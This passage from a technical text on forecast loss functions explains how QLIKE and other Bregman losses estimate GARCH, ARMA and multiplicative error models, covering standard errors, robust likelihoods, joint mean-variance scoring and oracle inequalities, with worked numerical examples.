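Only the first term in the bracket contains the forecast, and the coefficients that maximise the likelihood are those that minimise total QLIKE.

The gamma distribution gives the same loss. The ratio $r^2/f$ is the square of a standard normal variable, so it has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is a gamma distribution with shape ½. For a gamma variable with shape $k$ and mean $f$, the negative log density is $k$ times QLIKE plus terms that don't depend on the forecast. The curvature weight of half of QLIKE is $1/(2f^2)$, which is one over the variance of the outcome, as it should be, because the variance of $r^2$ is $2f^2$. In an ARMA model the outcome has the same variance whatever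 its mean, so the weight is constant and the loss is squared error.

Programs usually drop the term $\log r^2$. Patton, for example, writes the loss as $\log f+r^2/f$. This saves a calculation and avoids an infinite loss on days when the price does not change. The return is then zero, which makes the full QLIKE infinite for every forecast, while the short form is just $\log f$. However, the level of the short form has no meaning by itself. Recording returns as decimals instead of percentages lowers it by $\log 10{,}000$, about 9.2, per observation, and can make the total negative. The difference in loss between two sets of coefficients does not change.

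### Four days of returns

Suppose the returns on four days are 1, −2, 0.5 and 3 percent, and the first variance forecast is 1. The table compares coefficient set A, $(\omega,\alpha,\beta)=(0.1,0.1,0.8)$, with set B, $(0.1,0.3,0.6)$.

| Day | $r^2$ | $f$, A | $f$, B | $\log f+r^2/f$, A | $\log f+r^2/f$, B | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
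| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 7.88 | 7.12 | 61.39 | 59.06 |
| Sum | | | | 13.33 | 12.89 | 71.49 | 70.78 |

Set B has the lower loss under both loss functions. Its variance forecasts respond more strongly to the −2 on the second day, which raises the loss on the quiet third day and lowers it on the fourth.

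The last day contributes 59% of the first total for set A and 55% for set B, compared with 86% and 83% under squared error. The shares of the first total depend on the units, so the full QLIKE gives a fairer comparison. The last day accounts for 66% of its total of 7.14 for set A and 59% of its total of 6.69 for set B. Large returns therefore affect both losses, but squared error much more. If the last return had been 6 instead of 3, its entry in the first total for set A would have risen about fourfold, from 7.88 to 31.05, and its squared error about twentyfold, from 61 to 1,213.

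To improve on set A, a program needs the slope of the sum with respect to each coefficient,

$$\sum_t \frac{f_t-r_t^2}{f_t^2}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial\theta},\qquad\text{with, for example,}\qquad \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial\alpha}=r_{t-1}^2+\beta\,\frac{\partial f_{t-1}}{\partial\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha$, the second and third days contribute −3.00 and 2.98 and the fourth contributes −23.61, so the sum falls as $\alpha$ rises. *Estimation and Inference for Multiplicative Error Models via Analytical Derivatives* (Scaffidi Domianello, 2026) shows that, for a wider class of models with this recursion, each step of the search can be an ordinary regression. The step regresses the relative errors $r_t^2/f_t-1$ on the relative slopes $(1/f_t)\,\partial f_t/\partial\theta$ and adds the result to the current coefficients. The method needs only first derivatives, and its matrix is always positive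 semidefinite, which removes one common cause of a failed search.

Applying one such step to $\alpha$ alone moves it from 0.10 to 0.98 and lowers the sum from 13.33 to 8.97. An $\alpha$ of 0.98 is implausible for daily returns. Four days are too few for a reliable fit, and here a single large return determines the result.

Scaffidi Domianello follows the standard practice of setting the first forecast to the average of the series. An error in this value fades as in the ARMA model, with $\beta$ in place of $-\eta$. With $\beta=0.9$, 12% of the error is left after 20 days and about 0.5% after 50.

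### Why returns need not be normal

Daily returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, even after one divides them by their forecast standard deviation. This does not spoil the fit. Write $\sigma_t^2$ for the true conditional variance, $E[r_t^2\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}]$. The expected loss on day $t$ is

$$\log f_t+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{f_t},$$

which is smallest at $f_t=\sigma_t^2$. The only fact about the distribution that enters is its second moment.

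At the true coefficients, each day's contribution to the slope of the QLIKE loss has a mean of zero given the past, because $r_t^2/f_t-1$ does. Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, used this property to show that if a model has the conditional mean and variance right, maximising a normal likelihood generally gives consistent estimates whose errors are approximately normal in large samples. Francq and Zakoïan (2004), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of pure GARCH and ARMA-GARCH processes*, proved both properties of the estimates under mild conditions for GARCH models and for ARMA models with GARCH shocks.

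The conditions apply to the series and to the innovations $z_t=r_t/\sigma_t$. The series must be stationary, which for a GARCH(1,1) means that the average of $\log(\beta+\alpha z_t^2)$ is negative. This condition is weaker than $\alpha+\beta<1$. When $\alpha+\beta=1$, the average of $\beta+\alpha z_t^2$ is one but the average of its logarithm is negative, so the series is stationary even though it has no finite long-run variance.

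The usual standard errors also require the innovations to have a finite fourth moment. Some early proofs made the much stronger assumption that the returns themselves have one. With normal innovations, this holds only if $(\alpha+\beta)^2+2\alpha^2<1$, which narrowly fails for $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.89$, fairly typical values for daily data.

### Standard errors

If the innovations are not normal, the fit still estimates the same coefficients, but with different precision. Let $\kappa$ be the kurtosis of the innovations, $E[z_t^4]$, which is 3 for a normal distribution. In large samples the variance of the estimated coefficients is proportional to $\kappa-1$. Standard errors computed from the normal likelihood use 2 instead of $\kappa-1$, so the true standard errors are $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/2}$ times the reported ones. This ratio is about 1.3 for Student-t innovations with eight degrees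 of freedom ($\kappa=4.5$) and 2 for five degrees of freedom ($\kappa=9$).

Bollerslev and Wooldridge give formulas that remain valid without normality. They replace the assumed variance of $r_t^2/f_t-1$ with an estimate from the data. A shortcut is to estimate $\kappa-1$ once, as the average of $(r_t^2/f_t-1)^2$, and use it in place of the 2 in the variance of every coefficient. This requires the kurtosis to be the same every day. Scaffidi Domianello tested the shortcut on 10,000 simulated series at each of four lengths between 500 and 5,000 observations. It was biased in experiments where the variance of the relative errors switched every 50 observations between two levels, one four times the other, while fully robust formulas had negligible bias. Estimating the coefficients themselves does not require a constant kurtosis. Scaffidi Domianello recommends reporting both kinds of standard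 error.

No formula helps if the fourth moment is infinite, as it is for a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom or fewer. *The efficiency of the estimators of the parameters in GARCH processes* reports that if some moment below the fourth is also infinite, the estimator cannot reach its usual rate of convergence, at which quadrupling the sample halves the error. The error then shrinks more slowly, and the usual confidence intervals are wrong.

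### When the GARCH equation is wrong

All of this assumes that the variance follows the recursion for some $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas show that the fitted forecasts approach the best the recursion can achieve even when the model is wrong, and this result also holds for QLIKE. One of their examples is a stochastic volatility model, in which the logarithm of the variance has its own shocks that cannot be computed from past returns, so a GARCH(1,1) model is wrong.

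The bound on the shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{p\log T/T}$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $T$ is the number of observations. With three coefficients, this quantity is 0.144 for 1,000 observations and 0.079 for 4,000. The bound multiplies it by 47 times a constant that depends on the application, so it is more useful for judging how fast the shortfall shrinks with more data than how large it is.

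The result also requires thin tails. The squared innovations must have at least twelve finite moments, so the innovations themselves must have at least 24, which rules out Student-t innovations with 24 degrees of freedom or fewer. For heavy-tailed returns, one can therefore use the classical theory, which requires a correctly specified variance equation, but not this result.

### Fitting the mean and the variance together

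So far the mean return has been zero. In an ARMA model with GARCH shocks, the forecaster needs a mean $m_t$ and a variance $v_t$:

$$y_t=m_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t=\sqrt{v_t}\,z_t,\qquad v_t=\omega+\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+\beta v_{t-1}.$$

The normal likelihood, without constants, gives the loss

$$\log v+\frac{(y-m)^2}{v}.$$

If $m$ is right, this is QLIKE again, with $(y-m)^2$ as the outcome. If $m$ and $v$ are both unknown, the difficulty is that no loss has the variance alone as its best forecast. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has zero variance, and so does one that is certain to be 2, so such a loss would make zero the best forecast in both cases. If a fair coin decides between the two cases, the expected loss is the average of the two, so zero would still be the best forecast, even though the variance is now 1. This problem disappears when the mean is known to be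 zero, because the variance is then the second moment, which is the mean of $y^2$.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management (2017)* shows how to handle an unknown mean. The mean and variance together are equivalent to the first two moments, $m_1=E[y]$ and $m_2=E[y^2]$, since $v=m_2-m_1^2$. These moments are the means of $y$ and $y^2$, so a Bregman loss can target the pair.

The right generator is

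$$\varphi(m_1,m_2)=-\log(m_2-m_1^2).$$

It is strictly convex wherever the variance is positive. With two arguments, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane, whose slopes are

$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial m_1}=\frac{2m_1}{m_2-m_1^2}=\frac{2m}{v},\qquad \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial m_2}=-\frac{1}{m_2-m_1^2}=-\frac1v.$$

The outcome is the pair $(y,y^2)$. The Bregman loss is the height of $\varphi$ at the outcome minus the height of the plane there. The first of these does not contain the forecast. It is also infinite, because a single observation has no spread and $y^2-y^2=0$, so it has to go, just as $\log r^2$ had to go for a zero return. What remains is minus the height of the plane:

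$$\log v-\frac{2m}{v}(y-m)+\frac1v\big(y^2-v-m^2\big).$$

Collecting the terms over $v$ gives $y^2-2my+m^2$, which is $(y-m)^2$, and a stray $-1$. The result is

$$\log v+\frac{(y-m)^2}{v}-1,$$

the likelihood loss apart from a constant. According to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions (2017)*, any other strictly convex function of the two moments also gives a consistent loss for the pair, and essentially every consistent loss has this form. The Gaussian one is known among forecasters as the Dawid–Sebastiani score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation (2025)* gives its version for several series at once, with a covariance matrix in place of $v$.

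If the true mean is $\mu$ and the true variance $\sigma^2$, a forecast $(m,v)$ has an expected loss above the minimum by

$$\Big[\frac{\sigma^2}{v}-\log\frac{\sigma^2}{v}-1\Big]+\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{v}.$$

The first part of the joint loss is QLIKE for the variance, and the second is squared error for the mean, divided by the forecast variance. An error in the mean therefore counts for less when the forecast variance is large. Suppose two outcomes, 1 and 4, have forecast variances 1 and 9 and the same mean. Minimizing squared error gives an estimate of 2.5 for the mean, while minimizing the joint loss gives the second outcome a ninth of the weight of the first, so the estimate is 1.3.

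Because of the shared $v$, improving one forecast can raise the total loss. If the true mean is 0, the true variance is 1 and the mean forecast is 1, the excess loss is 0.69 for a variance forecast of 2 but 1 for the correct variance, because the inflated variance partly compensates for the error in the mean. Another joint loss would not remove the problem. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* proves that a loss can decrease with every improvement in a single component only if each component has a consistent loss of its own, which the variance does not have.

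One should check the mean equation before interpreting the variance equation. The GARCH recursion uses past values of $\varepsilon_t$, so an error in the mean also affects later variance forecasts. A poor variance equation can also distort the estimated mean.

### Student-t and logistic likelihoods

The normal likelihood has the right target under almost any distribution, but it is not robust to extreme returns. As the variance forecast $f$ rises proportionally, the loss from a day with return $r$ falls at the rate $r^2/f-1$, which has no upper limit as $r^2$ grows. Two alternatives limit the influence of extreme returns.

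One is to assume that the innovations have a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. Without constants, and doubled as before, the loss is

$$\log f+(\nu+1)\log\!\Big(1+\frac{r^2}{(\nu-2)f}\Big).$$

The corresponding rate is $(\nu+1)r^2/[(\nu-2)f+r^2]-1$, which never exceeds $\nu$.

*On a new robust method of inference for general time series models* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a logistic likelihood. The method divides the return $r$ by a scale $s$ instead of the standard deviation and maximises the density of the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. With $x=r/s$, the log-likelihood changes with $\log s$ at the rate $x\tanh(x/2)-1$. For large returns, this rate grows in proportion to the size of the return instead of its square.

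The table shows how much the last day in the example raises the forecast from 1.165. The logistic column uses a scale that would match the variance if returns were normal.

| Last return | Normal | Student-t, $\nu=5$ | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 29.9 | 4.5 | 8.7 |

If the innovations have a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows this, the normal likelihood needs 2.5 times as many observations as the Student-t likelihood to estimate the coefficients equally well. With eight degrees of freedom, it needs about 1.3 times as many.

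But neither alternative is a Bregman loss. Dividing the derivative of the Student-t loss by $r^2-f$ leaves an expression that still contains $r^2$, so the conditional variance is the best forecast under this loss only for some distributions. If $\nu$ is fixed at 5 and the returns are normal, the best forecast is about 1.22 times the variance. The fitted $\beta$ is then right, but $\omega$, $\alpha$ and the forecasts themselves are all about 22% too high. The forecasts still rise and fall on the correct days.

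Estimating $\nu$ removes this particular error, since the normal distribution is the limit as $\nu$ grows. But *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models (2010)* notes that the estimates remain inconsistent unless the true distribution belongs to the chosen family. If the innovations have the same distribution every day, the error is a constant factor, and multiplying all the forecasts by the average of $r_t^2/f_t$ corrects it. That average is also sensitive to extreme returns, but this does less harm than the same sensitivity in three coefficients would.

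Wang and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by redefining what the model estimates. They assume that the innovations $z$ are symmetric and that the average of $z\tanh(z/2)$ is 1, instead of the usual condition that the average of $z^2$ is 1. Under these assumptions, the estimates are consistent if the innovations have a finite mean absolute value, and approximately normal in large samples if they have a finite variance. This covers Student-t innovations with three degrees of freedom, for which the usual large-sample normal approximation fails when the model is fitted with the normal likelihood.

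The conditional variance is the squared scale times a factor that depends on the unknown distribution of the innovations. From the examples Wang and colleagues give, this factor is about 2.7 for uniform innovations, 3.1 for normal ones, 3.3 for logistic ones and 4.7 for a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. A forecaster who used the normal factor when the innovations followed that Student-t would understate the variance by about 35%. This is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether tomorrow will be more volatile than today, but someone who needs the variance itself has to use the squared returns again to set its level.

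The assumption of symmetry matters more in the joint model. With skewed innovations, the logistic fit of the mean equation no longer targets the mean. A third option is to assume only a correct mean and variance, as with the normal likelihood, but to weight the errors better. *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances (2024)* takes this approach and finds in simulations that the gains in precision over the normal likelihood can be non-trivial.

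### Durations, volumes and other positive series

Nothing in the QLIKE fit requires the outcome to be a squared return. A multiplicative error model describes any series that cannot be negative as

$$x_t=f_t\,\epsilon_t,\qquad f_t=\omega+\alpha x_{t-1}+\beta f_{t-1},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is a non-negative shock with mean one. *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE) (2026)* lists trading volume, the time between trades, and volatility measured from prices within the day as typical uses. GARCH is the case $x_t=r_t^2$ with $\epsilon_t=z_t^2$. Engle and Russell's model for the time between trades, from 1998, uses exponential shocks, and later work by Engle and Gallo allows any gamma distribution. As *Doubly Multiplicative Error Models with Long- and Short-run Components (2020)* points out, the shape of the gamma distribution does not matter for estimating the mean equation, and the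 gamma distribution need not be the true one. The shape only multiplies the QLIKE total by a constant. It does matter for the standard errors, and a full gamma likelihood cannot estimate it when the series contains zeros, for example when two trades carry the same time stamp. Scaffidi Domianello's remedy is to estimate the variance of the shocks from the average of $(x_t/f_t-1)^2$, which needs no logarithm.

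### The recursion as a tracking problem

The ARMA, GARCH and multiplicative error models share one recursion, and it has a link to Bregman losses that does not depend on any of the three models. As mentioned at the start, Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas obtain the recursion by keeping the new forecast close to a constant $\bar f$, the last observation and the last forecast. In symbols, they choose the $f$ that minimises

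$$Q(f)=w_1L(\bar f,f)+w_2L(Y_{t-1},f)+w_3L(f_{t-1},f),$$

with non-negative weights that add up to one. The derivative of a Bregman loss with respect to the forecast is $\varphi''(f)$ times the forecast minus the outcome. Adding up the three terms therefore gives

$$Q'(f)=\varphi''(f)\,\big[f-(w_1\bar f+w_2Y_{t-1}+w_3f_{t-1})\big].$$

This is negative below the weighted average and positive above it, so the weighted average is the exact minimizer. The argument is the same as the earlier proof about the mean, applied to a hypothetical outcome that takes the three values with probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$.

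For a GARCH model with $\alpha+\beta<1$, the constant is the long-run variance, and the weights on the constant, the last squared return and the last forecast are $1-\alpha-\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With set A, the constant is 1 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. On the fourth day the last squared return is 0.25 and the last forecast is 1.3, so the new forecast is $0.1+0.025+1.04=1.165$, as in the table. The order of the arguments matters here too, because swapping the forecast and the three values in QLIKE would give the weighted harmonic mean of the values, 0.90.

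If the earlier forecasts are substituted back into the problem, the new forecast is the single number that best fits the whole past of the series, with weights that decline geometrically and a penalty for differing from $\bar f$. With $\beta=0.8$, an observation counts about a ninth as much as one ten days more recent. Score-driven models also move their forecasts towards a better fit to the latest observation, but their updating rule solves such a problem only approximately.

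In an ARMA model with a positive moving-average coefficient, the last forecast has a negative weight, $-\eta$. The weighted average still minimises $Q$, but the third term now decreases with distance from the last forecast, so the recursion is harder to describe as tracking.

The curvature weight $\varphi''(f)$ multiplies the whole bracket, so squared error, QLIKE and the Poisson loss all give the same 1.165 for given weights and a given constant. The losses differ only in the fitting step, where each can lead to different weights and a different constant.

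## Choosing a Bregman loss for estimation

If some value of the coefficients reproduces the conditional mean in every period, every Bregman loss leads to that value, and the choice of loss affects only how much data it takes to get close to it. If no value does, different losses generally lead to different coefficients, and so to different approximations of the conditional mean.

### The estimating equation

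The coefficients enter the loss only through the forecast. The derivative of a Bregman loss with respect to the forecast is $\varphi''(f)(f-y)$, so by the chain rule the average loss is flat in $\theta$ where

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varphi''(f_t)\,(Y_t-f_t)\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial\theta}=0,$$

with one such equation for each coefficient. Every term is a forecast error multiplied by two factors. The slope $\partial f_t/\partial\theta$ measures how strongly the coefficient moves that period's forecast, and it comes from the model alone. The curvature weight $\varphi''(f_t)$ is the only place where the choice of loss enters: it is 2 for squared error, $1/f_t$ for the Poisson loss and $1/f_t^2$ for QLIKE.

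If the model is correct, there is some $\theta_0$ at which the forecast equals the conditional mean in every period, so the error $Y_t-f_t$ has a mean of zero given the past. The slope and the curvature weight are known at the end of period $t-1$, so multiplying the error by them leaves its conditional mean at zero. The true coefficients therefore solve the equation on average, whatever the weight.

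The coefficients $\theta_0$ are also the only minimizer of the expected loss. By the earlier split into noise and distance, the expected loss at any other $\theta$ exceeds that at $\theta_0$ by the average of $L(\mu_t,f_t(\theta))$, which is positive unless the two sets of forecasts coincide. Patton proves this for every Bregman loss and connects it with Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon's 1984 theory of pseudo-maximum likelihood. The proof requires that changing the coefficients changes the forecasts, a condition that fails for an ARMA model whose two coefficients cancel.

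A model can give the correct mean for the information it uses even if it leaves out relevant information. Patton takes a series with normal shocks that depends on its last five values, and fits a model with only the last two. Because the series is normal, its mean given two past values is a linear function of them, so the smaller model has the correct mean and all Bregman losses lead to the same coefficients.

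### Which member is the most precise

To compare the precision of the losses, take a model with one coefficient. Write $w_t$ for the curvature weight, $g_t$ for the slope and $e_t=Y_t-f_t$ for the error, all at the true coefficient, and let $V_t$ be the variance of $Y_t$ given the past. In a large sample the estimating equation is nearly linear around $\theta_0$, and solving it gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta_0\approx\frac{\sum_t w_t g_t\,e_t}{\sum_t w_t g_t^2}=\frac{\sum_t (w_t g_t^2)\,(e_t/g_t)}{\sum_t w_t g_t^2}.$$

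The right-hand side is a weighted average. Each period supplies its own rough estimate of the coefficient, which misses by $e_t/g_t$, and the fit averages these misses with weights $w_tg_t^2$. The misses have mean zero given the past, so they are uncorrelated across periods, and the variance of $e_t/g_t$ is $V_t/g_t^2$. An average of uncorrelated estimates is most precise when each counts in inverse proportion to its variance, which here means a weight of $g_t^2/V_t$. The loss produces that weight if

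$$\varphi''(f_t)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(Y_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1})}.$$

For an arbitrary Bregman loss, the variance of $\hat\theta$ multiplied by the sample size approaches

$$\frac{E[w^2g^2V]}{(E[wg^2])^2},$$

and the smallest value that this can take is $1/E[g^2/V]$. Zhang, Jiang and Shang (2009), in *New aspects of Bregman divergence in regression and classification*, prove the corresponding result for regressions with several coefficients and independent observations. In their theorem, too, the precision depends on the loss only through the second derivative of the generator.

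This explains why ARMA and GARCH models use different losses. In an ARMA model with constant shock variance, $V_t$ is constant, so the best curvature weight is constant and the loss is squared error. In a GARCH model the outcome is the squared return $r_t^2=\sigma_t^2z_t^2$. Its conditional mean is $\sigma_t^2$ and the conditional mean of its square is $\kappa\sigma_t^4$, where $\kappa$ is again the kurtosis of the innovations. Hence

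$$\operatorname{Var}(r_t^2\mid\mathcal F_{t-1})=\kappa\sigma_t^4-\sigma_t^4=(\kappa-1)\,\sigma_t^4.$$

The best weight is proportional to $1/f_t^2$, which gives the QLIKE loss. This choice does not depend on $\kappa$, as long as $\kappa$ is the same every day. QLIKE therefore gives the most precise estimates of any Bregman loss for a correct GARCH model, even if the returns are far from normal.

The difference is large for daily returns. Under squared error the formula contains the average of $\sigma_t^4\,r_{t-1}^4$. Since $\sigma_t^2$ is at least $\alpha r_{t-1}^2$, this average is finite only if the returns have a finite eighth moment. With $\alpha=0.10$, $\beta=0.89$ and normal innovations, even the fourth moment is infinite, so the formula gives no finite variance for least squares. Under QLIKE the squared curvature weight divides the same terms by $\sigma_t^8$, leaving $r_{t-1}^4/\sigma_t^4$,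 which is at most $1/\alpha^2$.

More generally, if the variance of the outcome is proportional to $f^p$, the best weight is $f^{-p}$, which is the weight of the power-family loss with $k=2-p$. When $p$ is unknown, one can fit the model with any Bregman loss and then regress the log squared errors on the log forecasts. The slope estimates $p$ if the error distribution has the same shape at every forecast level.

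A Bregman loss can give observations the right weights for their variance only if the variance depends on the forecast. In an ARMA model with GARCH shocks, the variance changes over time but not with the forecast of the level, so no choice of $\varphi$ produces the right weights. Getting them requires modelling the variance too, as the joint likelihood for mean and variance does.

### How much precision is at stake

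Suppose the mean of $Y$ is $c\,x$, where $x$ is 1 for half the observations and 9 for the other half, and the true $c$ is 1. The estimating equation then has a solution in closed form for each of the three common losses:

$$\hat c_{\text{squared error}}=\frac{\sum x_iY_i}{\sum x_i^2},\qquad \hat c_{\text{Poisson}}=\frac{\sum Y_i}{\sum x_i},\qquad \hat c_{\text{QLIKE}}=\frac1n\sum\frac{Y_i}{x_i}.$$

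All three estimates are weighted averages of the ratio $Y_i/x_i$, with weights $x_i^2$ for squared error, $x_i$ for the Poisson loss and 1 for QLIKE. An observation at $x=9$ therefore gets 81 times the weight of one at $x=1$ under squared error, nine times the weight under the Poisson loss, and the same weight under QLIKE. The table gives the variance of each estimate divided by the smallest of the three variances.

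| Variance of $Y$ | Squared error | Poisson | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.64 | 20.8 |
| Proportional to the mean | 1.09 | 1 | 2.78 |
| Proportional to the squared mean | 1.95 | 1.64 | 1 |

In the last row the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, so the ratio $Y/x$ is equally precise at both values of $x$ and should get equal weight at each. Least squares puts 81/82 of the weight on the half of the sample with $x=9$. This nearly discards the other half, so least squares needs almost twice as many observations as QLIKE for the same precision. In the first row the variance of the ratio is 81 times as large at $x=1$ as at $x=9$. QLIKE weights the noisy ratios as heavily as the precise ones, and its estimate has 20.8 times the variance of the least squares estimate.

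Squared error looks like the safer choice in the table only because the high value occurs half of the time. If $x$ is 9 for one observation in 82 and the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, that observation gets half of the total weight in the least-squares fit. The least-squares estimate then has 20.8 times the variance of the QLIKE estimate. Volatile days are also rare, so daily returns are closer to this case than to the one in the table.

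Zhang and colleagues checked the theory on a yes-or-no outcome. They simulated 500 samples of 500 observations each, in which the log-odds of a "yes" depended on six normally distributed predictors with coefficients of 3 or −3. They fitted each sample with two Bregman losses for such an outcome, the log loss and the exponential loss used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. The curvature weight of the log loss, $1/[f(1-f)]$, is one over the variance of the outcome. The weight of exponential loss is proportional to $[f(1-f)]^{-3/2}$, which puts too much emphasis on probabilities near 0 and 1. As the theory predicts, the log loss gave estimates that varied less and were closer to the true values.

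The choice of loss made much less difference when Zhang and colleagues used the forecasts only to classify cases as "yes" or "no". Across ten test sets of 1,000 cases, the average error rate was 7.15% with log loss and 7.21% with exponential loss. A modest error in a probability changes the classification only if the probability is near one half.

They also found that the choice of loss does not matter in large samples for a local regression on one predictor, which fits a separate small model around each value of that predictor. The forecasts within each small model are nearly equal, so they have nearly the same curvature weight, which cancels from the estimating equation. The choice of loss affects precision only when the same coefficients produce both high and low forecasts, as in an ARMA or GARCH model.

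### When no coefficients are right

If no $\theta$ reproduces the conditional mean, the estimating equation usually still has a solution. The fit then minimises the average of $L(\mu_t,f_t(\theta))$, a distance between the forecast and the conditional mean that depends on the chosen loss.

Patton illustrates the effect with an outcome $Y=X^2+\varepsilon$, where $X$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is independent standard normal noise. The forecaster wrongly fits a straight line, $f=b_0+b_1X$, using the exponential Bregman loss with constant $a$, whose curvature weight is $2e^{af}$.

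One can solve this without heavy algebra. The weight is proportional to $e^{ab_1X}$, and multiplying a normal density by an exponential of $X$ gives another normal curve with the same variance and a shifted centre. Here the centre moves from 1 to $m=1+ab_1$. The fitted line is therefore the ordinary least-squares line for a predictor centred on $m$. For such a predictor, the least-squares line through $X^2$ has slope $2m$ and intercept $1-m^2$. Putting $b_1=2m$ into $m=1+ab_1$ gives $m=1/(1-2a)$, and so

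$$b_1=\frac{2}{1-2a},\qquad b_0=1-\frac{1}{(1-2a)^2}.$$

| $a$ | Centre $m$ | Intercept $b_0$ | Slope $b_1$ | Line meets the parabola at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | $X=-0.5$ and $1.5$ |
| 0 (squared error) | 1 | 0 | 2 | $X=0$ and $2$ |
| 0.25 | 2 | −3 | 4 | $X=1$ and $3$ |

A negative $a$ gives more weight to errors at low forecasts, so the line is flat and fits the left side of the distribution well. A positive $a$ has the opposite effect. Patton notes that the line is not identified at $a=0.5$, where the formula divides by zero. The choice of loss does not always matter when the model is wrong. For example, if $X$ had a mean of zero, the best line would be flat at a height of 1 for every permitted $a$.

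These lines would differ even with unlimited data, because each exactly minimises a different expected loss. The next table shows how much each line's expected loss exceeds that of the true conditional mean, $X^2$, including under losses the line was not fitted to minimise. The losses are on different scales, so comparisons make sense only within a column.

| Line fitted with | Scored with $a=-0.5$ | Scored with $a=0$ | Scored with $a=0.25$ |
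|---|---|---|---|
| $a=-0.5$ | 0.63 | 3.06 | 16.3 |
| $a=0$ | 1.98 | 2.00 | 11.1 |
| $a=0.25$ | 130 | 7.00 | 6.87 |

In each column the line fitted with the scoring loss does best, as it must. Most mismatches raise the excess loss by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, but the steep line scores 130 in the column where the best line scores 0.63. It does so badly there because it forecasts −7 for an outcome near 1 when $X=-1$, and the loss with $a=-0.5$ weights errors most heavily at very low forecasts.

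### What the oracle inequality guarantees

Patton's example assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the estimates from a wrong model also miss the best line that the model allows. The theorem of Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas, already mentioned for GARCH models, bounds this additional error. Learning theorists call such a result an oracle inequality because it compares the fitted rule with the one that an all-knowing oracle would pick from the same class.

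Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected average loss of the rule $\theta$ over the next $M$ observations, given the first $T$, where $M$ is a fixed fraction of $T$ or a multiple of it. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss on the first $T$ observations, and let $p$ be the number of coefficients. For large enough $T$,

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\inf_{\theta}R(\theta)+47\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{p\log T}{T}}$$

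with a probability of at least about $1-1/\log T$. The constant $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the long-run variance of the losses. The probability approaches one slowly. Ignoring a smaller term, it is 86% for 1,000 observations and 93% for a million. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas say that sharper versions of both the probability and the factor 47 are possible, and that they aimed only for the classic rate of convergence.

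The assumptions concern the data, the forecasts and the loss. A hidden state follows its own stable process, and each observation is a function of the current state plus a shock whose size may also depend on the state. The shocks are independent over time and of each other, and have the finite moments already mentioned. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas call these location-scale processes in the final version, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2024.

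The forecasts follow the recursion $f_t=\alpha_0+\alpha_1Y_{t-1}+\beta_1f_{t-1}$, where the coefficients lie in a bounded set, $\alpha_1$ is positive and $\beta_1$ is between zero and some limit below one. The recursion may also switch between several sets of coefficients depending on the size of the last observation, which makes $p$ three times the number of sets. The theorem doesn't require $\alpha_1+\beta_1<1$, a common condition in GARCH models, as long as the influence of the distant past on the forecasts fades quickly enough. The loss must be a Bregman loss with enough finite moments. For positive outcomes, squared error, QLIKE, the Poisson loss and the other two losses with a matching likelihood all qualify.

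The theorem says nothing about whether the recursion suits the data. To see what is missing, write $R^*$ for the expected loss of the true conditional mean. Then

$$R(\hat\theta)-R^*=\underbrace{\inf_\theta R(\theta)-R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat\theta)-\inf_\theta R(\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The oracle inequality bounds the estimation error, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but the approximation error remains. In Patton's example, the approximation error under squared error is 2 at every sample size.

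The size of the approximation error depends on the process. For a first-order autoregressive series observed with added noise, the best linear forecast is the Kalman filter, which converges to the recursion above. The approximation error therefore disappears in a long sample, and an ARMA(1,1) model fitted by squared error becomes as good as any forecast. When a GARCH(1,1) model is fitted by QLIKE to data from a stochastic volatility model, some error remains however long the sample, because the true conditional variance does not follow a GARCH model.

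The theorem does not cover data from an actual GARCH process, which has no hidden state because past observations determine the variance completely. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas leave that case to later work but expect the same proof strategy to work. For such data, one can use the classical theory of Francq and Zakoïan.

### Whether to fit with the loss that scores the forecasts

The inequality compares $\hat\theta$ with the best rule under the loss used to estimate $\hat\theta$. If the model is wrong and the forecasts will be scored by squared error, the inequality gives no guarantee for a QLIKE fit. This suggests fitting with the loss that will be used to score the forecasts, advice that goes back at least to Clive Granger in 1969. *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (Hansen and Dumitrescu, 2022) shows that this is not always best.

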